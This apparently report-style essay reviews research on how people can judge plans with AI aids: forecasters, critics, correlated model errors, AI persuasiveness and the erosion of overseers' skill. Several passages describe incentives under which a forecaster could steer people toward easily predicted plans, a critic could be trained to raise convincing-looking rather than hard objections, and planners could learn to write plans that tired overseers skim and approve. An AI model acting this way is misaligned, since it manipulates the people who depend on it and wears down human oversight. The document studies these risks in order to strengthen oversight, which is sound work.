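An outcome forecast, such as a 70% chance of full service at the clinic by noon on Monday, is much less detailed than a narrative simulation, but people can later check it against what happened. Research plans are good for studying such forecasts because experts can rate a plan, carry it out and then rate the results.

### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

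Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out research ideas in natural language processing. Other experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had written 24. All were new ways of prompting language models, for purposes such as reducing bias or improving factual accuracy. Each researcher named some preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, without learning whether a person or an AI had written it.

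The researchers had three months and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details such as the datasets but not the proposed method, and each wrote a short paper about the results. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from. Similar reviewers had already scored the written proposals in an earlier study.

| Average score (1 to 10) | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
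|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Before anyone carried out the ideas, reviewers scored the AI's significantly higher than the human ones on all four measures. Afterwards, the AI's ideas scored lower on all four, although these differences weren't significant when each idea counted once. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly further than the human ideas' did, so reviewers had evidently overrated the AI's ideas relative to the human ones. Whether the AI's ideas were actually worse is less certain. The paper also counts all 181 reviews separately, which gives human ideas a significant lead on most measures. But reviews of the same project aren't independent evidence, so the comparison by idea is safer.

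The most worrying result for someone choosing between plans is that early scores barely predicted later ones. The correlation between an idea's early and later overall scores was −0.09 for the AI's ideas and 0.16 for the human ones. Reviewers' preference for one AI idea over another was therefore almost no help in predicting which would turn out better. With 24 ideas, these estimates are imprecise. The true correlation for the AI's ideas could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.3, and disagreement among reviewers would weaken any correlation. Even so, the result is discouraging for organisations that choose plans by asking experts to read them.

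### What the reviewers had assumed

Reviewers often assumed that the proposed method would work. One wrote that success was "pretty hard to predict" and that the idea would make a solid paper if the experiments went well. A score given on that basis measures the plan's value if it succeeds and leaves out its chance of success.

Considering the chance of failure can reverse a choice between plans. Suppose one plan would be worth 8 points if it worked and another would be worth 6, and either would be worth 2 if it failed (the numbers are invented). A reviewer who assumes success prefers the first plan. But if the first has a 30% chance of working and the second has an 80% chance, their expected values are 3.8 and 5.2, so the second is better. A good forecast would give the reviewer those probabilities.

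Some flaws were hard to see in the proposals. One of the AI's ideas included an experiment on a dataset that did not exist, so the researcher removed the experiment. This flaw resembles the clinic's import tool that can't read the old files, though a quick search would have revealed it. Other flaws, such as weak comparisons with existing methods and heavy computing requirements, were at least partly visible from the start, but reviewers mostly raised them after seeing the experiments.

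Reviewers also gave the AI's ideas credit for steps that nobody carried out. One idea excited them partly because native speakers of several languages would rate the results. The researcher used an AI rater instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human ratings. In all, researchers replaced human evaluation with an AI rater for six of the AI's ideas and none of the human ideas. Si and colleagues found the same overall pattern after leaving out those six, so such changes explain only a small part of the drop.

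The AI's ideas came from a model that is now long outdated, and the study covered only one kind of research. The people carrying out AI ideas worked an average of 94 hours, compared with 113 for the other group. This may have hurt the results slightly, although reviewers found the two groups' work about equally faithful to the original ideas. The team also excluded one idea because it was too vague to carry out, even though vagueness is one way a plan can fail.

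### Choosing the better of two ideas

A model may be able to learn to predict how well a proposal will do, even if experts can't. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. The forecaster reads a research goal and two ideas for reaching it, then predicts which idea will do better on most of a set of standard tests. For example, it might predict which of two methods for getting a chatbot to break its rules will do better on at least two of three tests.

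The team took the ideas and results from published papers, which gave 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. The forecasting system works in three steps:

1. **Search.** A model looks for earlier papers about similar ideas, or about parts of the new one, and repeats the search until it has enough.
2. **Summarise.** It reads each paper in full, extracts what bears on the question and discards irrelevant papers.
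3. **Predict.** A version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on the 6,000 past pairs, picks the likely winner.

The team asked for each prediction twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted it as correct only if the model picked the right idea both times. The system got 77% of the test pairs right. GPT-4.1 without the fine-tuning got about 52%, and other leading models of the time did about as well.

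The paper describes the ordinary models as no better than random guessing, which is a little harsh. A model that made a new random guess each time would score only 25% under this scoring rule, so a score of 52% may reflect some skill. The improvement from fine-tuning is large either way. The same training raised GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model with older knowledge, only from 45% to 54%.

For the human comparison, 25 researchers judged 45 pairs within their own areas, with five researchers judging each pair and taking about nine minutes per prediction. The majority's choice was right on 48.9% of the pairs, no better than chance, while the system was right on 64.4%. Even the best researcher on each topic, identified from the results on these same pairs, averaged only 60%.

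The researchers hardly agreed on which ideas would win, either. Individual predictions matched the majority of their five-person group 75% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare with the agreement between conference reviewers. If all five members had guessed at random, their predictions would still have matched the majority about 69% of the time.

The system's advantage is less certain than the paper's phrase "by a large margin" suggests, because it is only seven pairs out of 45. With a sample of 45 pairs, the system's true accuracy on questions like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 77%. The evidence that experts find this task very difficult is more convincing, because it fits what happened to the ratings in the execution study.

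A judge would have to take the system's predictions on trust, because the accurate version names a winner without explaining why. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering, accuracy fell to 48%. They acknowledge that the lack of explanation leaves little room for people and the AI to work together beyond deciding which ideas to try first.

### Checks for leaked answers and superficial cues

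A forecaster that has already seen the answers can score well without foresight. To prevent this, the team included in every test pair at least one idea published after June 1, 2024, when GPT-4.1's knowledge ended, and limited the search to papers from before that date. They also instructed the model that wrote the descriptions to leave out any results.

The system might still have relied on superficial cues, so the team tested for several. It was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older idea had won. It slightly favoured longer descriptions but still recognised many failed ideas that had long descriptions. Adding the name of a famous laboratory to the losing idea made little difference.

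The team then had a language model propose hundreds of other cues, such as more advanced mathematics or a narrower focus. Across 289 of them, the system's accuracy averaged 81.3% when the cue favoured the winning idea and 68.5% when it favoured the losing one. The system seems to use some of these cues, or something related to them, but not to depend on them completely.

Hints in the descriptions themselves are harder to rule out. The descriptions came from finished papers, whose writers already knew which method had won and may have explained it more carefully or confidently. The team reduced this risk by taking the description of an older method from the paper that introduced it. A forecaster judging the clinic's plan would have no such hints, because nobody has written a paper about how the clinic's move went.

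Wen and colleagues also tested the system on ideas that had never appeared online, apparently from the same collection that the 43 researchers carried out. The system compared each new idea with an existing method and was right on 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. The result would mean even less if most of the new ideas did worse than the existing methods, because always choosing the existing method would then have scored well too. The descriptions of the ideas also came from papers written after the experiments. The test largely rules out leaked results as an explanation, but it is only modest evidence that the system can judge a proposal before anyone starts work.

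A later study, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), found that small fine-tuned models could match or beat leading models at this kind of comparison. Both studies measured the forecaster alone, so neither shows whether its forecasts would help a judge make better decisions.

### People who forecast with an AI assistant

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, gave forecasts to people. In November 2023, 991 participants predicted six quantities about five weeks ahead, including the number of refugees and migrants crossing the Mediterranean in December and the number of flights in operation on New Year's Eve. Every participant had to consult a chatbot at least once.

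The chatbot had three versions. One ran on GPT-4-Turbo with instructions to reason like a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Its instructions were to start from how often similar things had happened, adjust for the details of the case, and give a range. Another ran on the same model with instructions to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar things had happened. The control group had a much weaker model that refused to make forecasts.

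| Average error (lower is better) | Control | Superforecasting assistant | Overconfident assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Without the bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

Both assistants reduced people's errors, by 24% and 28%, a difference that was not significant. Surprisingly, deliberately bad advice helped about as much as good advice. One question, about the computing power of the bitcoin network, explains much of this, because people with the superforecasting assistant did slightly worse on it than the control group. Without that question, the superforecasting assistant was significantly better than the other one, but the researchers decided to exclude it only after seeing the data.

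People using the overconfident assistant still forecast more accurately than the control group, even though the assistant's own forecasts were often very inaccurate. When the team asked it directly about Mediterranean arrivals, its answer was 471% too high, while the superforecasting assistant's was 20% too high. Its forecast for the number of flights was 46% too high, yet the people using it had the smallest errors of any group on that question.

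Many people most likely did not know the right order of magnitude. Few people know whether the world has ten thousand flights a day or a million, so even a number that is 46% too high could prevent a much worse guess. The dollar-rouble exchange rate is easier to look up, and on that question people with the overconfident assistant had slightly larger errors than the control group. A clinic's manager already knows something about the clinic, so a poor forecast would probably do more harm in that case.

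The study by Schoenegger and colleagues is now mostly of historical interest because it used GPT-4-Turbo, which is long out of date. It also can't show what an assistant adds to a person working alone, because the control group had a chatbot too. The researchers found no consistent evidence that the assistants helped weaker forecasters more, or that they made the crowd's combined forecast worse by making individual forecasts more alike. They didn't measure over-reliance, which here would mean abandoning a good forecast for the assistant's bad one.

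### AI forecasters and the best people in 2026

AI forecasters have improved greatly since then. The forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of its best human forecasters with a team of the best bots in four consecutive quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), which summarises the platform's analyses, the human team did better in all four. In May 2026 the human forecasters were still ahead of every individual bot, though the gap was closing.

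The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's running test, which uses events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won Metaculus's seasonal tournament on September 5 against hundreds of entrants, and that other AIs came second and fifth.

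There are good reasons to be cautious about claims of parity between AI systems and superforecasters. "Indistinguishable" means only that the data didn't show a difference. The superforecasters on ForecastBench made their predictions in 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute estimates statistically how they would compare with systems answering newer questions. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects to comparing steadily improving AI with this fixed group of people. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an obvious interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

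Tournament victories are not strict comparisons either. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), an essay by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, likens them to exhibition matches. Still, the best AI systems now seem roughly as good as the best people at forecasting public events over weeks or months.

AI forecasters may not be as good at predicting how the clinic's Monday will go. About half of ForecastBench's questions concern figures with long published histories, such as share prices, which suit AI well. The other half come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and forecasters receive the current market price or crowd forecast with each question. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculated that 442 of the forecasters on ForecastBench had done worse than repeating that price, and that none had clearly beaten it. A forecaster can therefore do well on these questions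 by carefully using other people's judgement, but there is no market forecast to use for whether the clinic's import tool will work.

Evaluating a plan also requires a conditional forecast of what will happen if the clinic carries it out. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions.

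### What happens after a plan and what the plan causes

Even a perfect conditional forecast can favour the wrong plan. In an invented example, 200 clinics have moved to a new computer system, half with strong technical teams and half with weak ones. 80% of the strong teams moved everything in a weekend (plan A), while 80% of the weak teams moved one department at a time (plan B).

| Clinics whose move succeeded | Strong teams | Weak teams | All |
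|---|---|---|---|
| A: everything in a weekend | 56 of 80 (70%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 62 of 100 (62%) |
| B: one department at a time | 16 of 20 (80%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 48 of 100 (48%) |

Plan B's success rate is ten percentage points higher than plan A's for both strong and weak teams. But plan A succeeded more often overall, because strong teams usually chose it and they do better with either plan. A forecaster who learned from these records could accurately report that 62% of clinics that choose A succeed, compared with 48% of those that choose B, but a clinic that used these numbers to choose would pick the worse plan.

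The judge needs to know the plan's effect, or how the same clinic would do under each plan. If all 200 clinics used plan A, 50% would succeed (the average of 70% and 30%), compared with 60% if they all used plan B.

This mistake wouldn't show up in the forecasts' track record, because moves with a 62% forecast will succeed 62% of the time as long as clinics keep choosing plans as they did before. The forecasts would become inaccurate only once clinics followed them and weak teams also began choosing plan A.

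The simplest remedy is to tell the forecaster about the team. If the clinic knows its team is strong, the relevant figures are 70% and 80%, which favor plan B. Alexander suggests that AI could do this on a large scale by forecasting outcomes under many combinations of circumstances and comparing cases that differ only in the decision. He reports that at least one company does something like this, but that nobody has studied how well it works. The method also depends on including every circumstance that affects both the choice and the result.

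The clinic's choice can mislead a forecaster. If someone asks how the move will go "if the clinic chooses the weekend plan", an AI might reasonably infer that a clinic willing to risk that plan has already tested its import tool. That inference would raise the forecast without making the plan safer. It is better to describe what the clinic has tested and ask how the move would go under each plan if someone else had chosen it for the clinic.

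The difference between predicting an outcome and estimating a plan's effect on it sometimes matters less. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) gives the example of a shop deciding which customers to send an offer. Marketing often has the most effect on people who already spend a lot, so ranking customers by predicted spending can work about as well as estimating the effect on each one, and spending is easier to predict. The same approach can fail badly when whatever makes people choose a plan also makes them succeed, as the clinics show.

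### Testing causal forecasts

Causal forecasts are difficult to test because the clinic can't move its records twice and compare the results. Researchers can, however, replay a computer game from a saved position with only one decision changed. Alexander describes a Forecasting Research Institute project that uses Freeciv, a civilisation-building strategy game, to test forecasts this way.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) reports early results from simulated worlds of this kind. The researchers run one copy of a world unchanged and another with an intervention, such as an extra 500 gold, then check whether knowing about the intervention improves a model's forecasts. In one trial, telling Claude Opus 4.5 about an intervention involving a switch to a republic made its forecasts much worse. Its accuracy stayed about the same when the condition described no real change, so the conditional wording wasn't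 the problem. The model seems to have misjudged what the intervention would do. This was a small pilot with a model from 2025, and newer models may well do better.

Results from economics are more encouraging. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) had AI forecast the effects of a broad range of economic interventions from researchers' preregistered plans. These forecasts are causal because a treatment effect is the difference an intervention makes. The main screened sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

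The AI also gave a range for each effect, from its 10th to its 90th percentile, which should contain the true result 80% of the time. Vivalt found these ranges fairly well calibrated, and they were wider for effects that were harder to predict. This difference in width would be particularly useful to a judge, who could rely less on the forecast when the range was wide. The AI did much better than people had in earlier research, though on a different set of papers.

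This is probably the closest evidence that AI can forecast a plan's effects. But such studies measure average effects, often across many people, and researchers choose interventions whose effects they can measure. The clinic will make only one move, so an average over many clinics would give it only part of the information it needs.

### Decision markets

Economists and computer scientists have studied a related problem with forecasts used to make decisions. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a forecast. A decision market has a separate market for each possible action. The organisation using it compares the prices, chooses an action and cancels the trades on the other actions, because nobody will learn how they would have turned out.

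Choosing the plan with the best forecast can reward dishonest forecasting. Suppose the market correctly gives one plan an 80% chance of success and gives another 30%, but one trader knows the second plan's true chance is 70%. If the trader corrects the price to 70%, the organisation still chooses the first plan and the trader earns nothing. If the trader pushes the price to 81%, the organisation chooses the second plan. The trader then profits on average, because 81% is much closer to the truth than 30% was, but the organisation has chosen the plan that is less likely to succeed.

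*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) credits Othman and Sandholm with showing that this can happen in certain decision markets even when the trader has no stake in the decision. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes a remedy by Chen and colleagues, in which the organisation chooses partly at random. It usually picks the plan with the best forecast but gives every plan some chance. It also pays proportionally more when it draws an unlikely plan, so traders can expect the same reward for accuracy on every plan.

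Choosing plans at random, regardless of a team's ability, would also solve the problem with strong and weak teams. Strong teams would be no more likely than weak ones to use plan A, so the success rates would reflect the plans themselves. But a clinic is unlikely to choose at random how to move its patients' records, and it probably shouldn't when the plan is serious. Random choice is more practical for small decisions that an organisation makes hundreds of times.

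Even if an AI forecaster does not care about money, training can create a similar incentive. If developers reward a forecaster only for its accuracy on plans that people adopt, training could favour forecasts that steer people towards plans whose results are easy to predict. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) applies decision markets to software agents that learn from results, and treats always following the best forecast as the naive rule.

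### Checking a forecaster's record

A judge who can't check a forecast directly can still check the forecaster's record, starting with calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

Calibration isn't enough for choosing between plans. If 60% of all plans succeed, a forecaster that gives every plan 60% is perfectly calibrated and completely useless for choosing. The Brier score measures whether forecasts also distinguish one case from another. For *N* forecasts, it is

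(1/*N*) × sum of (forecast − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The forecaster that always answers 60% would score 0.24. One that correctly gives half the plans 90% and the other half 30% would score 0.15, and its forecasts would actually help someone choose.

Checking a forecaster's calibration takes many cases. If a forecaster gives 20 plans a 70% chance each and is exactly right, anywhere from 10 to 18 of them could easily succeed. Ten successes is also the expected result if the true chance is 50%. With 100 plans, the likely range narrows to between 61 and 79 successes. Few organisations carry out 100 comparable plans, and the clinic may replace its records system only once a decade.

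An organisation can also use a large record of past forecasts to correct a forecaster that is consistently too confident or too cautious. Metaculus adjusted a bot's probabilities with a formula based on how its earlier forecasts turned out, which modestly improved accuracy. But an organisation needs resolved cases before it can calculate the adjustment.

Testing the forecaster on old plans provides more cases, but an AI may already know how those plans turned out. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on several claims that AI had matched superforecasters, because they relied on past events, and cites research showing that models can't convincingly pretend not to know something. An organisation's private records are safer, provided the AI has never seen the results and nobody has rewritten the plans in hindsight.

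A record of real decisions also leaves out the plans that people rejected. If a forecaster wrongly gives a good but unusual plan a 10% chance of working, the judge will probably reject it and never discover the mistake. The forecaster's record could look excellent even if its forecasts for unusual plans are far too pessimistic.

Results that share a cause are weaker evidence of a forecaster's accuracy than the same number of independent results. According to Alexander, forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and some experts think this may be one large mistake repeated across many related questions. Similarly, twenty clinics that buy the same software may all succeed or fail for the same reason, so a forecaster that gets all twenty right may have been right only about that shared cause.

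Forecasters with a good record in one area may not do well in another. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which superforecasters underestimated progress on AI tests between 2021 and 2023, and were slower to correct their forecasts than machine-learning researchers were. No forecaster can have a record on the event the report covers, because it has never happened. The report recommends testing forecasters on intermediate milestones and giving more weight to those who do well.

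The clinic could do this on a small scale by asking, before it approves the move, for the chance that the import tool will read ten sample records on Wednesday, or that a trial export will finish within six hours. It would know the outcomes within days and could drop a forecaster that did badly. But a forecaster that predicts exports well could still be unable to predict how the front-desk staff will cope on Monday.

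Forecasts about long plans are the hardest to check. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the questions resolved so far were mostly the shortest-term ones, so even the leading test provides little evidence about forecasts years ahead. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked an AI forecaster about a philanthropic project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. After five minutes, it gave a 7% chance that the rate in the United States would halve by 2040. It supported this with facts that a judge could look up today, including that more than 200 viruses cause colds. The forecast can't be tested for many years, and according to the AI, the country doesn't routinely count colds, so it may be hard to tell even in 2040 whether the rate has halved.

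## Where the judge still relies on AI judgement

A judge has to take a forecast almost entirely on trust. Every other aid also includes at least one step the judge can't check. In a critique, the AI chooses which flaws to mention. In a claim decomposition, it chooses which claims matter, and in a simulation, it determines how the world responds.

| Aid | What the judge can check unaided | What the judge takes on trust | What can stay invisible |
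|---|---|---|---|
| Critique | Whether the named flaw is really there | That the critic mentioned the flaws that matter | Any flaw the critic didn't mention |
| Claim decomposition | Each listed claim, if evidence exists | That the plan depends on these claims | Missing steps, about which the plan claims nothing |
| Quotations without a verdict | Whether the source contains the passage | That the search found the most relevant sources | Contrary evidence that the search missed |
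| Outcome simulation | Whether the story follows the plan's steps | How people, software and suppliers respond | Events the simulator left out, and better plans |
| Outcome forecast | The forecaster's record, if it is long enough | The number | The reasons for the number, and outcomes nobody asked about |

A judge who looks into a false objection may well find that it is false, but nothing prompts the judge to look into an objection the critic never raised.

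### How a useful critic can hide a loss

Suppose a set of plans contains 100 flaws (all numbers here are invented). A judge working alone catches 30 of them. A critic finds 60, and the judge accepts 90% of those findings, so the critic's list leads to 54 catches. That leaves 46 flaws, of which the critic missed 40 and the judge wrongly dismissed 6. The total depends on how hard the judge still looks for these:

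Judge searches as before: 54 + 0.30 × 46 = 67.8

Judge's own search falls to 10%: 54 + 0.10 × 46 = 58.6

Both totals are about twice what the judge would catch alone, so an organisation that measured only the total would see an improvement either way. But if the critic always misses the same 40 flaws, the judge who has stopped searching catches 4 of them, compared with 12 when working alone. The fall in catch rate in the October study of candidate answers and subtasks may have a similar cause.

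Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on which flaws the critic misses. Of the 60 flaws the critic finds, the judge catches 54.6 instead of 18, a gain of 36.6. Of the other 40, the judge catches 8 fewer. The critic therefore does harm overall if the flaws it misses are, on average, more than about 4.6 times as harmful as those it finds. This is quite possible for the clinic, because critics tend to miss omissions, and the lack of a way back could do far more harm than a badly timed training session.

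The calculation also assumes that the flaws the judge notices are unrelated to those the critic notices. If the critic's 60 flaws include all 30 that the judge can find alone, further searching by the judge could recover only about 3 of the dismissed findings, for a total of 57.

### Mistakes that models share

An organisation could add a second critic, but this helps only if it catches flaws that the first one misses. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes. Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so the measurement has to allow for this. A simple version is

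similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement),

where two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. The team's own measure also considers which wrong answers the models give and how confident they are.

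In one experiment, all nine models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after adjustment for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of answers from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was right 51% of the time and the small Qwen model only 41%. An AI critic may therefore rate a plan too highly if a similar model wrote it.

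Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones shared more of their mistakes, even with models from other developers. These models are now old, and the comparison used only multiple-choice questions. The researchers acknowledge they hadn't shown that similarity causes the bias.

Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with a dataset's labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time. But the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the researchers estimate the number of independent judges that would supply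 as much evidence:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are worth about 1.4 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a greater loss for a larger panel.

Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the labels. If a label is wrong, every judge that chooses the right response is marked wrong on that item. A rough calculation suggests that wrong labels on 3% of items would produce a correlation of about 0.33 between otherwise independent judges with this level of accuracy. This could explain much of the 0.56, though probably not all of it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of AI judge made errors in the same places, and lists disagreement among human raters as one possible cause.

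### A critic from another developer

It is unclear how much an organisation gains by getting its critic from a different developer than its planner. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors. But in the newer test by Hossain and colleagues, the average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. This comparison included only six leading models, so it isn't conclusive, but it suggests the choice of company may matter less than it used to.

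The leading models' errors correlated at only 0.07 with those of much smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A weaker critic might therefore be the more useful second opinion. The table assumes that the first critic finds 60% of flaws and that the correlations from the experiment also apply to missed flaws.

| Second critic | Finds alone | Correlation with the first | Flaws found by at least one |
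|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 60% |
| Equally good, with unrelated errors | 60% | 0 | 84% |
| Equally good, similar to the first | 60% | 0.56 | 71% |
| Weaker, but different from the first | 40% | 0.07 | 74% |

The weaker critic adds slightly more than the equally good one. It would probably also raise more false objections, which the table doesn't include. In the experiment itself, adding five small models to six leading ones raised majority-vote accuracy from 67.3% to 71.3% on one dataset and from 90.0% to 91.5% on another. On the second dataset, though, the three leading models from different companies did better, at 93.3%.

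A critic from another developer could help with leniency towards a similar planner and with quirks of a single model, but it can't supply facts that none of the models have. Neither company's model knows whether the clinic's import tool can read the old files, so the tool still needs testing even if both models agree that it probably can. A second critic also doesn't keep the judge searching for problems, and a longer list of objections may make it easier to stop. The October study found that a person who hasn't seen the critics' lists is a better source of independent errors.

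### When an aid is persuasive

In the worked example, the judge accepts 90% of the critic's correct findings. That is useful only if the judge also rejects most of the false ones, and a persuasive AI could convince people of both.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and researched them in advance, moved people 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. A group of the debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and studied what it would have said, but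 the AI still moved people about four points more than they did.

In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p, and AI raised it by about 21p.

The advantage seems to come from the amount of information AI can supply. Its conversations contained about 37 fact-checkable claims. When the team limited the AI to replies as short and slow as a debater's, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was also almost unrelated to whether people felt the persuader had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

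A long critique with many specific points may therefore convince a judge partly because it is long. The evidence is indirect, since the AI was instructed to persuade and people weren't asked to check its claims. The study also concerned opinions about policy, whereas a judge can compare an objection with the relevant step of a plan. The result is probably most relevant to aids that argue for a verdict, such as a full case for approving the plan. Adding an opposing AI, as in debate, would expose the judge to two AIs that are trying to persuade them.

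When the team contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring for politics but less so for plan evaluation, because a judge may approve a plan minutes after reading the case for it.

Limiting an aid's length would probably reduce the risk. An organisation could show the judge a few short objections, each tied to a specific step, and leave out any general argument for or against the plan. But this wouldn't remove the risk, because the AI with short, slow replies was still as persuasive as the coached debaters.

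### Judges who get out of practice

The worked example assumes that the judge's own search falls from 30% to 10% because the judge puts in less effort. If the judge has also lost the skill to search, removing the aid won't restore it to 30%. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this loss of skill is likely, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer".

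Mitchell and colleagues' argument, published in August, builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Bainbridge argued that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator has to take over in the unusual cases that require the most skill. Mitchell and colleagues add a feedback loop to her argument. Overseers who are tired or out of practice approve plans quickly, particularly fluent ones. If developers treat those approvals as signs of success and train on them, the planner learns to write plans that are easy to skim, and the overseers then get even less practice at careful judgement.

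This is a position paper with no new experiment, and the evidence for lasting loss of skill is limited. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews the best-known case, a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. After their hospitals introduced AI assistance, the doctors found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in 22.4% of unassisted procedures, down from 28.4%. The study was observational, so another change at the same time may have caused the drop. Research on pilots may be more relevant to evaluating plans. It found that automation left their manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next.

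Surveys link heavy AI use to weaker critical thinking, but *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that data collected at a single time can't establish a decline. People who dislike careful checking may use AI more. Raters in DeepMind's fact-checking experiments became more accurate with practice, which is some evidence against a decline. But their task required a verdict on every sentence, which may have maintained their skills in a way that approving a finished plan would not.

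Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that people evaluate a search engine's results themselves, whereas with an agent they have to authorise actions while a complicated plan is already running. This answer is good for live supervision but weaker for a written plan, which the clinic can take a week to consider. They also address the objection that better explanations would solve the problem, replying that people need their own judgement to evaluate an explanation, and that no explanation will help someone who has been approving actions all day.

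Their proposed remedies include regular work without AI, breaks, rotating people between tasks, and giving the decision to someone who doesn't benefit from approval. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether overseers catch them. This is a good way to detect a decline, but if the judge uses a critic, the organisation should make sure the critic doesn't mention the planted error. Otherwise the test measures whether the judge accepts a correct objection, and a judge who had stopped looking for errors could still pass.

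A record of approvals is a poor substitute for such a test. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) notes that someone can keep reviewing and approving an agent's actions while giving them only superficial attention. Review times that fall while approval rates stay the same could be a warning sign, though Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking them is a form of workplace surveillance.

### Is checking the aid easier than judging the plan?

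Some people consider reliance on AI acceptable as long as checking the aid is easier than judging the plan. Leike and the 2022 summarisation team made essentially this argument for critiques. On this view, the judge doesn't need to know how the critic found the problem, just as a patient doesn't need to know how a doctor chose which test to order.

Even a critic that uses the same model as the planner can find new errors. *VeriHarness* (2026), which describes a system for checking AI work on long tasks, gives several reasons. The checker can focus on one claim at a time, look up evidence for it, and compare several attempts at the same task to see where they differ. It can also use checklists based on earlier failures, which may reveal a requirement that every attempt omitted. Such a checklist might well include a way back to the old system. These are reasons to expect a better critic, but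 they don't show that a person can judge the critic's output.

The opposing view is that the aid does not remove the original difficulty, because the judge cannot tell whether a list of objections is complete without already knowing everything that is wrong with the plan. Using another AI to check the list raises the same question about that AI. Training can make this worse, because a critic trained on people's approval may learn to raise objections that look convincing and avoid those that people find hard to follow.

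Each side seems to be right about a different decision. One serious objection that holds up is enough to reject a plan or send it back, but approving a plan takes some assurance that no such objection exists, which a critique can't provide. So the case for relying on aids is much stronger when the judge uses them to reject or repair a plan than when the judge approves a plan because they raised no serious objection. But the judge eventually has to approve a plan, because the clinic has to adopt one.

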